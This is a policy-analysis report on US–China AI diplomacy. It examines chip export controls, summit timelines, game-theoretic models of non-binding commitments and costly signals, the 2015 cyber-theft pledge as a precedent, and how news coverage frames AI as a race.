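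The aim is to create demand for chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese firms. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to win nearly 80% of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told the newspaper that growing confidence in these suppliers was the main reason Beijing complained less about the controls in September than it had under Biden.

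The market shares are weak evidence that the Chinese chips are good, because American law and Chinese pressure both keep competitors out. Chinese developers were still renting Nvidia chips abroad, which they would have had less reason to do if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) quotes Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, calling the controls the "key obstacle" to China's progress in AI.

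### Copying and access to American models

A developer with too few chips can save computing power through distillation, which means sending many questions to someone else's strong model and training its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

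OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios blamed mainly Chinese entities for large-scale copying, an accusation Beijing rejected.

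The companies can see patterns in their customer records that outsiders can't check, and they have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic also supports strict chip controls. Its numbers may well be right, but a count of exchanges does not show how much they improved the Chinese models. The dispute matters for cooperation because American officials hoped to get laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model will be reluctant to tell that competitor how it detects misuse.

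Governments and companies can also restrict access to the models themselves. In June 2026, temporary limits restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, so the new limits probably affected customers in friendly countries more. The November rule, however, removed an export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control had been part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

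### Controls and meetings by date

| Date | Controls and countermeasures | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad US chip controls | |
| 17 October 2023 | US tightens the controls | |
| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree in Woodside to hold AI talks |
| 14 May 2024 | | AI talks in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi meet in Lima |
| 2–3 December 2024 | US targets Chinese chipmaking; China bans some mineral exports to the US | |
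| April 2025 | US restricts the H20; China restricts seven rare earths after new US tariffs | |
| July 2025 | US allows the H20 again | Trade talks under way |
| 29 September 2025 | US affiliates rule | |
| 9 October 2025 | China's wider rare-earth controls | |
| 30 October 2025 | Both sides agree to suspend recent controls | Trump and Xi meet in Busan |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales | |
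| May 2026 | On 31 May, BIS confirms that its controls cover Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad | On 14–15 May, Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold AI talks |
| June 2026 | Temporary limits on foreign access to some Anthropic models | |
| 20–25 September 2026 | | AI talks in Manhattan; Trump and Xi agree on the incident channel in Washington |
| 16 November 2026 | US rule on data centres abroad | |
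| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Whether new controls stopped talks

No AI meeting is known to have been cancelled because of American chip controls. The United States tightened its controls in October 2023, four weeks before the two presidents met at Woodside, and they still agreed there to hold AI talks. Most of the new rules took effect two days after the meeting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American rules. China's commerce ministry said the warning undermined the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Washington softened the wording, and trade negotiators met again in London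 the next month.

Export controls came closest to stopping the talks in October 2025, when Trump nearly called off the Busan meeting. His immediate complaint was about China's rare-earth controls, but China had introduced them shortly after the US affiliates rule. The US rule may therefore have helped start the dispute, although AI was a small part of the meeting's agenda.

The November 2026 rule was the hardest test because it took effect on the day of the summit. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' common understandings (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*), but also asked for consultations. Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport. Alicia Garcia Herrero,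 an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing knew the administration was divided over the rule and saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls.

China sometimes punishes the United States by suspending talks. It stopped maritime safety talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024, both times over Taiwan. It has not visibly done this over chips. It may think that it would lose the chance to complain about the controls in person.

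Export controls can limit what a meeting achieves even when they don't prevent it. The Geneva talks of 2024 are the best example, since attendees say the Chinese side quickly turned to export controls. The new rule may also be one reason Trump and Xi produced no written understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Whether talks delayed controls

The evidence is better here. The suspension of the affiliates rule after Busan is the clearest case because BIS published it. The Financial Times report on the pause in summer 2025 is consistent with it but relies on unnamed sources.

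The autumn of 2026 seems to have followed the same pattern. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bessent spent months pushing for the rule on data centres, while Trump's courtship of Xi and some advisers' doubts slowed it down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a milder approach. On 16 November, the day he left for Asia, Trump described one view in his administration as "you don't want to insult China" and declined to say that it was wrong. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule the same day. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The newspaper's sources are mostly anonymous, and its account flatters Bessent, but the BIS statement confirms that Commerce had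 not been the driving force.

The delay ended before the summit, probably because of a scandal. Huang resigned from Nvidia days earlier, after reports of his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. She had worked for a Singaporean company under scrutiny for diverting Nvidia chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that the scandal made lax controls politically untenable, and that the administration wrote the rule to tighten them without antagonising Beijing too much. Without the scandal, Trump might have waited until after Shenzhen or the G20 summit in Miami.

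In these cases, Trump was mainly protecting trade and his relationship with Xi. No report attributes a delay to the AI safety talks. The delays are therefore not evidence that discussing AI incidents weakens the chip controls, since the pressure to delay the controls would exist even if the leaders discussed only soybeans and rare earths.

### How little a few cases can establish

Five major meetings went ahead soon after new or clarified American controls: Woodside, the London trade talks, Busan, the Manhattan talks and Shenzhen. If each control had a 30% chance of cancelling the next meeting, the chance of all five going ahead would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The chance of cancellation would have to be at least 45% for that probability to fall to 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result. The record is therefore evidence against the claim that controls nearly always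 stop talks, but it is consistent with a sizeable risk.

Even this calculation depends on too many assumptions. The five cases are not independent, because four took place under Trump and Xi, who were both trying to ease tensions. The cases also differ a lot, since the May 2026 guidance only confirmed an existing rule. The timing was not random either. If officials hold back the controls most likely to wreck a meeting, the controls we observe before meetings will be the ones they expected Beijing to tolerate.

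### Three positions

#### Controls make cooperation impossible

One argument is that China can't trust US safety proposals because the US government is trying to keep it behind. The Geneva talks fit this argument well, but the September 2026 agreement does not, because China accepted an incident channel while nearly all the export controls remained in force.

A weaker but more convincing claim is that export controls may rule out the kinds of cooperation that require openness about hardware. If the two governments wanted to verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know which chips a company had used. A Chinese company that had trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips could not answer honestly without giving Washington evidence for new penalties. An incident warning raises this problem much less, because it can leave out where the chips came from.

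#### Controls create a lead that makes talks affordable

Supporters of this position think a country with a secure lead can spend more time on safety and discuss it with its rival. Bessent led the AI talks while pushing for the November rule, which is consistent with this view. Remler interprets his actions as a signal that cooperation on AI risks will not compromise security.

The payoff table in the opening section shows both the attraction of this argument and its main difficulty. There, a state that is cautious while its rival hurries gets 0, and caution is worthwhile only if the state is more than 67% confident that its rival will be cautious too. Suppose that a larger lead raises the American payoff in that situation to 1, because the United States can lose some ground and still be ahead. The United States then needs only 50% confidence. But if the same controls lower China's payoff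 from 0 to −1, because it can't afford to fall further behind, China needs 75%. The controls have made caution cheaper for one country and more expensive for the other, and mutual caution needs both. (The numbers are invented, so they don't show which effect is larger.)

#### The two can be kept apart

The September 2026 talks tried to let the two countries cooperate while competing by leaving out chip controls, and China's list of the summit's results did not mention the controls. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963 and on rules for reporting nuclear accidents in 1971. Neither agreement required them to stop competing, and the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War.

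But the separation depends on both governments believing in it, and Beijing has had reason to doubt it since Busan, where Washington suspended a security control in return for minerals. Chinese officials therefore know that Washington can be willing to trade such controls for a large enough concession. The same people also handle both chip controls and the AI talks. Bessent was due to discuss testing standards and emergency communication with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen, days after pushing through the chip rule, and one official told the Los Angeles Times that he planned to raise the Nvidia scandal in his meetings.

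## What a non-binding commitment can signal

Three days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, the United States extended its chip controls. Chinese officials then had to decide how much to believe an American promise of restraint, and American officials faced the same question about Xi's remark on human control. A non-binding commitment is evidence of good intentions only if governments that intend to keep it are more likely to make it than governments that don't. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, usually with simple models in which one side knows something the other wants to know.

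### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, even if the sender is sincere. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still be informative. In their model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

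An AI incident warning shows how this works. Suppose an accident's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the government receiving the warning wants its response to match the severity. The government whose company caused the accident would like a slightly milder response. If it wants a response 0.02 lower, it can credibly distinguish up to five levels of severity. If it wants one 0.1 lower, only two reports are credible, "minor" for anything below 0.7 and "serious" for anything above. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the receiver learns nothing from any warning, because it expects the sender to understate every accident. (The numbers are invented, but a standard version of the model gives these results.)

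According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes, a sender can reveal everything it knows if both sides want exactly the same thing, but talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China fall somewhere in between because both want to avoid a shared disaster, but each wants to be ahead.

A promise of restraint is harder to believe than a report about an accident. In the payoff table from the opening section, each state gets 4 if both are cautious, 3 if it alone hurries, 2 if both hurry and 0 if it alone holds back. Each state is better off when its rival holds back, so each has a reason to say "we will be careful if you are". If a state loses nothing by saying this, its rival should ignore it.

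### How far a statement can move a wary rival

In practice, a public promise usually causes a dishonest government some trouble, because its own officials may quote the promise or other countries may complain. That trouble may or may not be enough to change what the rival does. The example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose there are two kinds of state. A cautious state has the payoffs above, and a hostile state always hurries. A cautious state does not know which kind it faces, and p is the chance that its rival is cautious. As the opening section showed, holding back is its best choice only if p is at least two thirds.

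If p starts at 0.5, and 90% of cautious states and 60% of hostile ones would publicly promise restraint, then a listener who hears that promise should revise p to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and hurrying 2.6, so the listener trusts its rival a little more but still hurries.

Now suppose the rival takes a more demanding step, which 90% of cautious states but only 20% of hostile ones would take. Then p rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Holding back is worth about 3.3 and hurrying about 2.8, so the listener holds back.

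The result depends heavily on how much trust there was at the start.

| Starting p | After the statement | After the costly act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

An easily made statement is enough in the last row, where trust was already close to the threshold, but in the first row even the act that requires sacrifice fails. Declarations can therefore have value, but they matter most between governments that already nearly trust each other, a description that fits Washington and Beijing poorly.

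A second statement of the same kind adds little evidence, because a hostile state willing to make the first would probably make the second for the same reasons. Two statements would raise p from 0.50 to 0.69, just above the threshold, only if they were independent. The two governments' joint support for several UN and summit texts therefore should not count as several separate pieces of evidence.

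Refusing to make an easy statement can be more informative than making it. In the example, if the rival stays silent, p falls from 0.50 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.20. American officials might have drawn a similar conclusion while China was declining to promise human control of nuclear weapons. That conclusion would have been too pessimistic if China was refusing mainly because it disliked the forum or objected to arms sales to Taiwan, since a cautious China would often have refused for those reasons too.

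### What makes a signal costly

A leader can make a message more credible in two main ways, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls tying hands and sinking costs. A president ties his hands by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking, so he suffers only if he breaks it. He sinks costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, and he can't recover it whether or not he keeps his word.

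In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his models don't explain.

A signal reveals what a government already wants, whereas a commitment changes what it will want to do later. In practice, the same act can be both. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two ideas, which other scholars had often confused. A law requiring American AI companies to report incidents would be a commitment even if Congress passed it for purely domestic reasons, because it would change what the government could learn and therefore what it could tell Beijing.

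#### The missing audience

Tying hands depends on an audience that punishes broken promises, and political scientists disagree about how often one exists. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that the public cares about national honour largely regardless of whether a leader has made an explicit threat. On this account, audience costs are relatively rare and tend to arise where the public already favours a hard line. Authoritarian governments also don't see the domestic pressures on a democratic leader the way the theory assumes they do.

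That work concerns threats, but the problem seems worse for promises of restraint. If an American president broke a promise to China about military AI, voters might not notice, and those who wanted a tougher policy might approve. If China appeared to be pulling ahead, he could lose more support by keeping the promise than by breaking it. In China the relevant audience is mainly the party leadership and the military, and outsiders have little idea whether either group would punish Xi for breaking a promise to the United States.

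#### When restraint reassures

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal has to be risky enough to deter a state that plans to exploit its rival, but not so risky that a trustworthy state won't send it.

Spending a lot of money may not distinguish a cautious state from a hostile one. Suppose a signal completely convinces the rival, which then holds back. A cautious state gains 2 points, because it gets 4 from mutual caution instead of 2 from mutual hurry. A hostile state gains 3, because it gets 5 from hurrying alone instead of 2. If the spending costs each state 2.5 points, only the hostile one will send the signal. For a signal to be useful, the hostile state must lose more than 3 points by sending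 it and the cautious state less than 2. Letting inspectors into a data centre might do this, since a government hiding a training run would lose its advantage, while one that wasn't would lose some privacy.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes laboratory tests of Kydd's model, which strongly supported the direction of the effects it predicts. But people in a laboratory don't have intelligence agencies or an election to win, so this is better evidence that the logic makes sense to people than that governments follow it.

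### Costly signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI and divides costly signals into four types. The last column of the table adds an example of each from US–China relations.

| Type | When the maker pays | CSET's examples | US–China example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | The Lima statement |
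| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large testing facilities | A staffed office for the incident channel, which neither government has announced |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continued verification of AI systems, tools that account for chips in data centres | Checks on large training runs, on which there is no agreement |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the maker can recover some over time | Research on more interpretable models, work on standards | Research on interpretability in both countries' AI plans |

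CSET defines a costly signal as one whose maker would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for going back on it. This definition is broad enough to include most public statements, but it leaves open whether the harm would be great enough to deter a dishonest government. A rival also learns very little from some burdensome measures. China, for example, requires companies to register many of their algorithms, but it does this largely to control what its own citizens see, and it would do so even if it intended to race.

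Companies can make a government's intentions harder to read, because they develop most of the leading AI systems and may not share their governments' aims. When an American laboratory releases a powerful model early, Beijing may read this as a decision by Washington. CSET also warns that several signals sent at once can contradict each other. For example, an American official might see the American chip rule as a limit on what China can build and the Shenzhen understanding as a limit on what both militaries may do, while a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the two that the United States wants restraint mainly from China.

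Concessions that require large sacrifices can also be ambiguous. When the United States suspended the affiliates rule in return for rare earths, it showed Beijing how much it needed the minerals but almost nothing about whether the American military would be careful with AI.

### Why governments leave promises informal

The two governments don't sign treaties, which may seem odd if credibility is so valuable. The legal scholar Guzman points out that international law provides few ways to enforce promises, yet states often make theirs even less credible by choosing non-binding forms and leaving out monitoring.

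*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives several reasons why states choose informal agreements. An informal agreement avoids a formal and very visible pledge, doesn't need ratification, can be made quickly and quietly, and is easier to change or abandon. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. By one count that Lipson cites, the 1963 nuclear test ban took eight years to negotiate, and SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons, took seven. The Senate never approved SALT II. If the United States and China had started negotiating an AI treaty at Woodside in November 2023 and taken seven years, they would finish in late 2030, long after the models that worried them at the start were out of date.

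Lipson notes that informal agreements, particularly oral ones, rarely specify what would count as a violation. He cites American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which cooperate but also spy on each other within limits that neither side has fully spelled out, so it is sometimes hard to tell cheating from permitted activity. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness, because nobody has defined a "major" military action.

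Lipson explains that a government may still keep an informal promise to protect its reputation, if it values future agreements enough. Invented numbers can show how much this depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a state gets 4 points a year if it keeps its promise. If it secretly hurries while its rival holds back, it gets 5 a year until the rival finds out, after which both hurry and get 2. Let d be the weight the state gives next year relative to this year, and q the chance that the rival discovers the cheating in any given year. The state does at least as well by keeping its promise if d(1 + 2q) is at least 1.

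With d at 0.8, a rival needs only a 12.5% chance each year of discovering cheating to deter it. If it has no chance, cheating is always the better choice. This is more encouraging than the one-off version of the table, in which a state that gets 5 from hurrying alone always hurries. Even two governments that distrust each other could keep a promise for years if they had a modest ability to check on each other.

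The calculation assumes the cheater will suffer later. Trump's remark after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins", suggests otherwise if he meant it literally. A government that expected one decisive victory would have little reason to protect its reputation afterwards. But the remark may just have been a slogan, and Trump's willingness to keep negotiating with Xi suggests he expects to need China's cooperation on other things.

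### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber-theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks to help its companies. This is the closest precedent for the AI commitments because the same two countries made a non-binding promise about secret activity that each suspected the other of continuing.

#### What they promised

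The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* quotes the main commitment, that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets. The two countries also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. Xi said there would also be hotline links.

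The White House published the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) includes a more general item, which affirms that "states should not" misappropriate intellectual property to give their companies an advantage. It describes how all states ought to behave rather than what China will do. Xi was more direct when he spoke beside Obama. He said both governments would "not engage in or knowingly support" such theft online, according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

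The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so Chinese hackers could steal the plans of an American fighter to help their air force without violating it. It did prohibit stealing the plans of an airliner to help a Chinese manufacturer sell a rival aircraft. Many thefts could serve both purposes, and an outsider would need to know who eventually used the data to tell whether a theft broke the pledge.

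#### The threat behind it

Xi made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks, and by August the American press was reporting that the US was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts that, a week before Xi's visit, Obama told business leaders he was planning measures to show Beijing that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

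Obama kept the sanctions available after the summit. When a reporter asked whether he was satisfied, he said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions" and promised to watch carefully.

The threat of sanctions made China more likely to comply, but it also made Xi's promise less informative. A government that planned to continue stealing could have made the same promise to delay the sanctions. Washington therefore learned more from what Chinese hackers did over the following months than from the promise.

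#### What FireEye counted

FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, looked for a change in behaviour by reviewing 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it identified 262 cases in which these groups broke into an organisation's network, 182 of them in the United States and 80 elsewhere.

Intrusions fell by 90% in two years, according to FireEye's figure in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The article also reports that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. Intrusions dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected Beijing had arranged this to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

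Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, including those of four semiconductor firms. FireEye lists ten sets of intrusions from about this period. In several of them, hackers had collected files, apparently ready to take them, but FireEye did not report seeing any trade secrets leave a network after the pledge. An intrusion alone did not prove a violation. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, said in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether hackers worked for the state or had economic motives, though the company was no longer seeing theft "at such a volume as before".

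#### Why the intrusions fell

Several explanations fit at least part of the record.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | There was a sharp drop just before the summit, and activity stayed low afterwards | The decline began more than a year earlier |
| Public exposure and criminal charges | The decline began soon after the charges of May 2014 | Some groups didn't change their methods at all |
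| The threat of sanctions | Reports of sanctions coincided with the drop in summer 2015 | It can't account for the start of the decline in 2014 |
| Xi's military reforms and campaign against corruption | Xi wanted central control and less private use of state resources | The main military reorganisation came only in December 2015 |
| Better hiding or late discovery | Victims may find an intrusion months or years after it begins | It would have to hide most of a fall that lasted two years |

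FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one event in a change that had already been under way for years. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, emphasised embarrassment over a 2013 report that exposed a Chinese military hacking unit, along with the charges against the unit's officers. His explanation is plausible, but it also reflects well on his own work, because he had founded the company that wrote the report.

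The counts have weaknesses too. FireEye mainly sees intrusions against its customers. The blog emptywheel (2016) complained that the company gave little detail about where the decline had occurred, and noted that the numbers might rise later as victims called FireEye about older intrusions. Such delays would most affect the latest months, which came after the pledge. If hackers broke into ten companies a month but half of the victims took a year to notice, the latest counts would show a 50% fall even though nothing had changed. Late discovery is a less convincing explanation for the full 90% decline.

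Most likely, pressure and Chinese reforms started the decline in hacking, and the summit gave Beijing a reason to reduce it further and keep it low for a while. Nobody can separate the effect of the 2015 pledge from that of the threatened sanctions, because Xi made the pledge to avoid them.

#### The relapse

The two governments reaffirmed the 2015 commitment in October 2017, under Trump. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. That December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their activity violated the commitment. Beijing denied the accusations.

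The timing suggests the promise depended on the wider relationship. By 2018 the United States and China were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from avoiding a quarrel over hacking. But the charges covered many years of hacking, including the period when FireEye's counts were low. Some of the apparent relapse may have been hacking that never stopped, or that had moved from the military to more careful intelligence officers.

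### The AI commitments compared

The cyber pledge banned a fairly specific act, there was a known penalty for breaking it, and private companies were already looking for violations. The AI commitments lack most of these features.

| Commitment | Cost to the maker | Could others see a breach? | Written down? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Moderate: lost trade secrets, possible sanctions | Partly, because companies find intrusions but seldom the motive | Yes, by both governments | Few intrusions at first, American accusations by 2018 |
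| UN resolutions on AI, 2024 | Very low | Rarely, because each government judges its own systems | Yes, in agreed texts | Further meetings, no known change to AI systems |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Low, unless a government wanted automated launches | No, short of access to command systems | Yes, in separate accounts | No published definition or checks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Low so far, potentially high when an accident happens | Partly, if a victim finds an incident without having received a warning | Yes, in nearly identical words | No office, definition or start date announced by 4 December |
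| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Anything from low to very high, depending on "major" | Seldom, because an attack rarely shows who or what ordered it | No | No Chinese confirmation by 4 December |

The Shenzhen understanding could require both governments to give up far more than the Lima statement does, because both militaries want to act faster with AI. But it is vague enough that each government can avoid most of that sacrifice by deciding later that an awkward case wasn't major.

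The incident channel is the most promising of the AI commitments as a signal, although it signals almost nothing today because agreeing to it required little of either government. But a government that uses it to admit an embarrassing accident does something that a government planning to exploit its rival would prefer to avoid. Repeated honest warnings would be close to what CSET calls instalment costs. The other government could also check some of the warnings against the experience of its own companies and hospitals, and gradually learn how reliable they were.

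### What else a promise can do

A government may make a public promise to inform a rival, but also to bind its own officials, set a norm for other countries or win credit at home. A statement that serves one of these purposes well may serve the others badly.

A leader's promise gives officials an argument to use inside their own government. Xi's promise to Obama may have mattered in this way in 2015. FireEye followed 72 groups, including military units, contractors, "patriotic hackers" and criminals, and doubted that Beijing directed all of them equally. Xi was already trying to stop officials from using state resources for private gain, and the promise gave him another reason to discipline them. An American or Chinese officer who opposes automated nuclear launches can similarly cite the Lima statement. Presidential statements have less effect on private companies, because neither OpenAI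 nor DeepSeek has to change anything unless the government turns the statement into a rule.

The cyber pledge was unusually successful at setting a norm. China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015, and in November G20 leaders adopted the principle in wording close to the Chinese outcome list. The American and Chinese position on human control of nuclear weapons has not spread in the same way. Russia has not joined it, and the United States voted against the 2025 UN resolution on the subject. A government that wants others to adopt a rule usually has to accept a forum where they can join it, and Washington was unwilling to do so.

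Domestic credit is the easiest benefit to obtain, because leaders get it on the day of the announcement and face any drawbacks later. Trump could tell Americans that he had arranged "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, and Xi could appear responsible without accepting a specific limit. The prospect of credit encourages wording that sounds strict but requires little, though it isn't always harmful, since leaders who gain from a summit are more likely to hold another. A government mainly interested in credit would announce a promise on television, while one that wanted to bind its military would also issue an order. Bessent's interview doesn't establish his motives, but no American order on the Shenzhen understanding had appeared by 4 December.

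### Whether symbols replace action

Critics worry that leaders will treat a declaration as a solution and lose interest in harder measures. An agreement can also hide a disagreement. Lipson's example is the Basic Principles Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972, on how the superpowers should behave. It was vague, and it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other parts of the world. The political scientist Alexander George called it "a pseudoagreement". An agreement on "human control" could be another if American officers take the phrase to mean that a person switches the system on and Chinese officers take it to mean that a person approves each attack, or the other way round.

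False confidence can be harmful. In the worked example, a government that mistakes the easy statement for the act that requires a sacrifice will think its rival is 82% likely to be cautious, when the right figure is 60%. It will then hold back, with a 40% chance of getting the worst result in the table.

Lipson also gives the best examples for a reply. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, and the Senate never ratified it, but his administration said that it "would not undercut" the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Despite many accusations of Soviet cheating, the United States did not exceed the treaty's overall limits until December 1986, a year after it would have expired. The Cuban missile crisis also ended through an informal agreement. In a secret part of it, the Americans told Moscow that they expected to remove their missiles from Turkey. Voters could hardly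 have held President Kennedy to that promise, since they didn't know about it, but it probably made the settlement easier for the Soviet leader to accept.

These cases show that an informal promise can restrain a powerful government, but both concerned weapons that the other side could count or photograph. The Lima and Shenzhen commitments concern software and officers' conduct, so this history supports them less than it supports the incident channel. The lack of progress after the Lima statement is also hard to blame on the statement itself. Biden left office two months later and the new administration had little interest in his talks, which is a simpler explanation than complacency.

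Officials' next steps are a reasonable test of whether a symbolic commitment has replaced action. The cyber pledge came with meetings twice a year at which each side had to account for its replies to the other. Washington and Beijing could do something similar for AI by each naming and staffing an office and exchanging a test message through the incident channel. Officials would then know whom to call, though these steps would not prove much about intentions because a dishonest government could take them too.

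## How news coverage frames the rivalry, and what that does to expectations

Diplomatic promises can only reassure people who hear about them, and most people do so through the news. That includes voters, legislators, company executives and probably many officials outside the small teams that draft the texts. News reports also influence how readers see the relationship between the two countries. When reports describe AI development as a race that one country will win, an agreement between the two looks like an exception or a trick.

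Critics of the race frame often assume that it is widespread, that it is wrong and that it makes cooperation less likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the frame could be widespread but accurate, or wrong but without influence on anyone.

### How often news reports describe AI as a race

CSET's *Mainframes*, published in 2020, covers more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, the magazine Foreign Affairs and the American defence website Defense One. The researchers looked for any description of AI as a contest between two or more actors, so they counted a "battle for talent" between companies as well as an "arms race" between armies. The number of articles using this frame grew after 2012, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. Most of these articles used the frame to explain events, but a growing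 share used it to argue for a change in policy or to criticise the frame itself. The Americans most often linked to calls for a change in policy came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

A year later, a larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Competition was by far the most common of the four, but its 1,702 occurrences amounted to only about 1.4% of the articles on AI. Most of the rest had no identifiable frame, and many were plain financial reporting.

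The real share could be higher or lower, because the search matched words such as "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would miss "the rivalry between Washington and Beijing over AI", and it could also include rivalry between businesses. Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or about 30%. Companies pay these services to publish their announcements, so a good part of this coverage was closer to advertising.

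Both studies end before ChatGPT and the American chip controls. The race with China has probably become a more common theme since then, but we found no newer count of the same kind.

#### Coverage in China and elsewhere

The most recent comparison across countries, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), used two language models to extract the morals of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Morals about risk, greed and bias were more typical of North American stories than of those from elsewhere, and morals about cooperation and collaboration were less typical. That seems to support the critics, but "competitiveness" was also less typical of the North American stories, which doesn't fit the idea that American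 journalists are especially fond of framing AI as a race.

Much of the negativity in North American AI coverage had little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions, but that 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative too. North American AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to five points after the researchers accounted for each article's general tone. The two models often chose different keywords for the morals, although human raters found most of each model's keywords at least moderately relevant.

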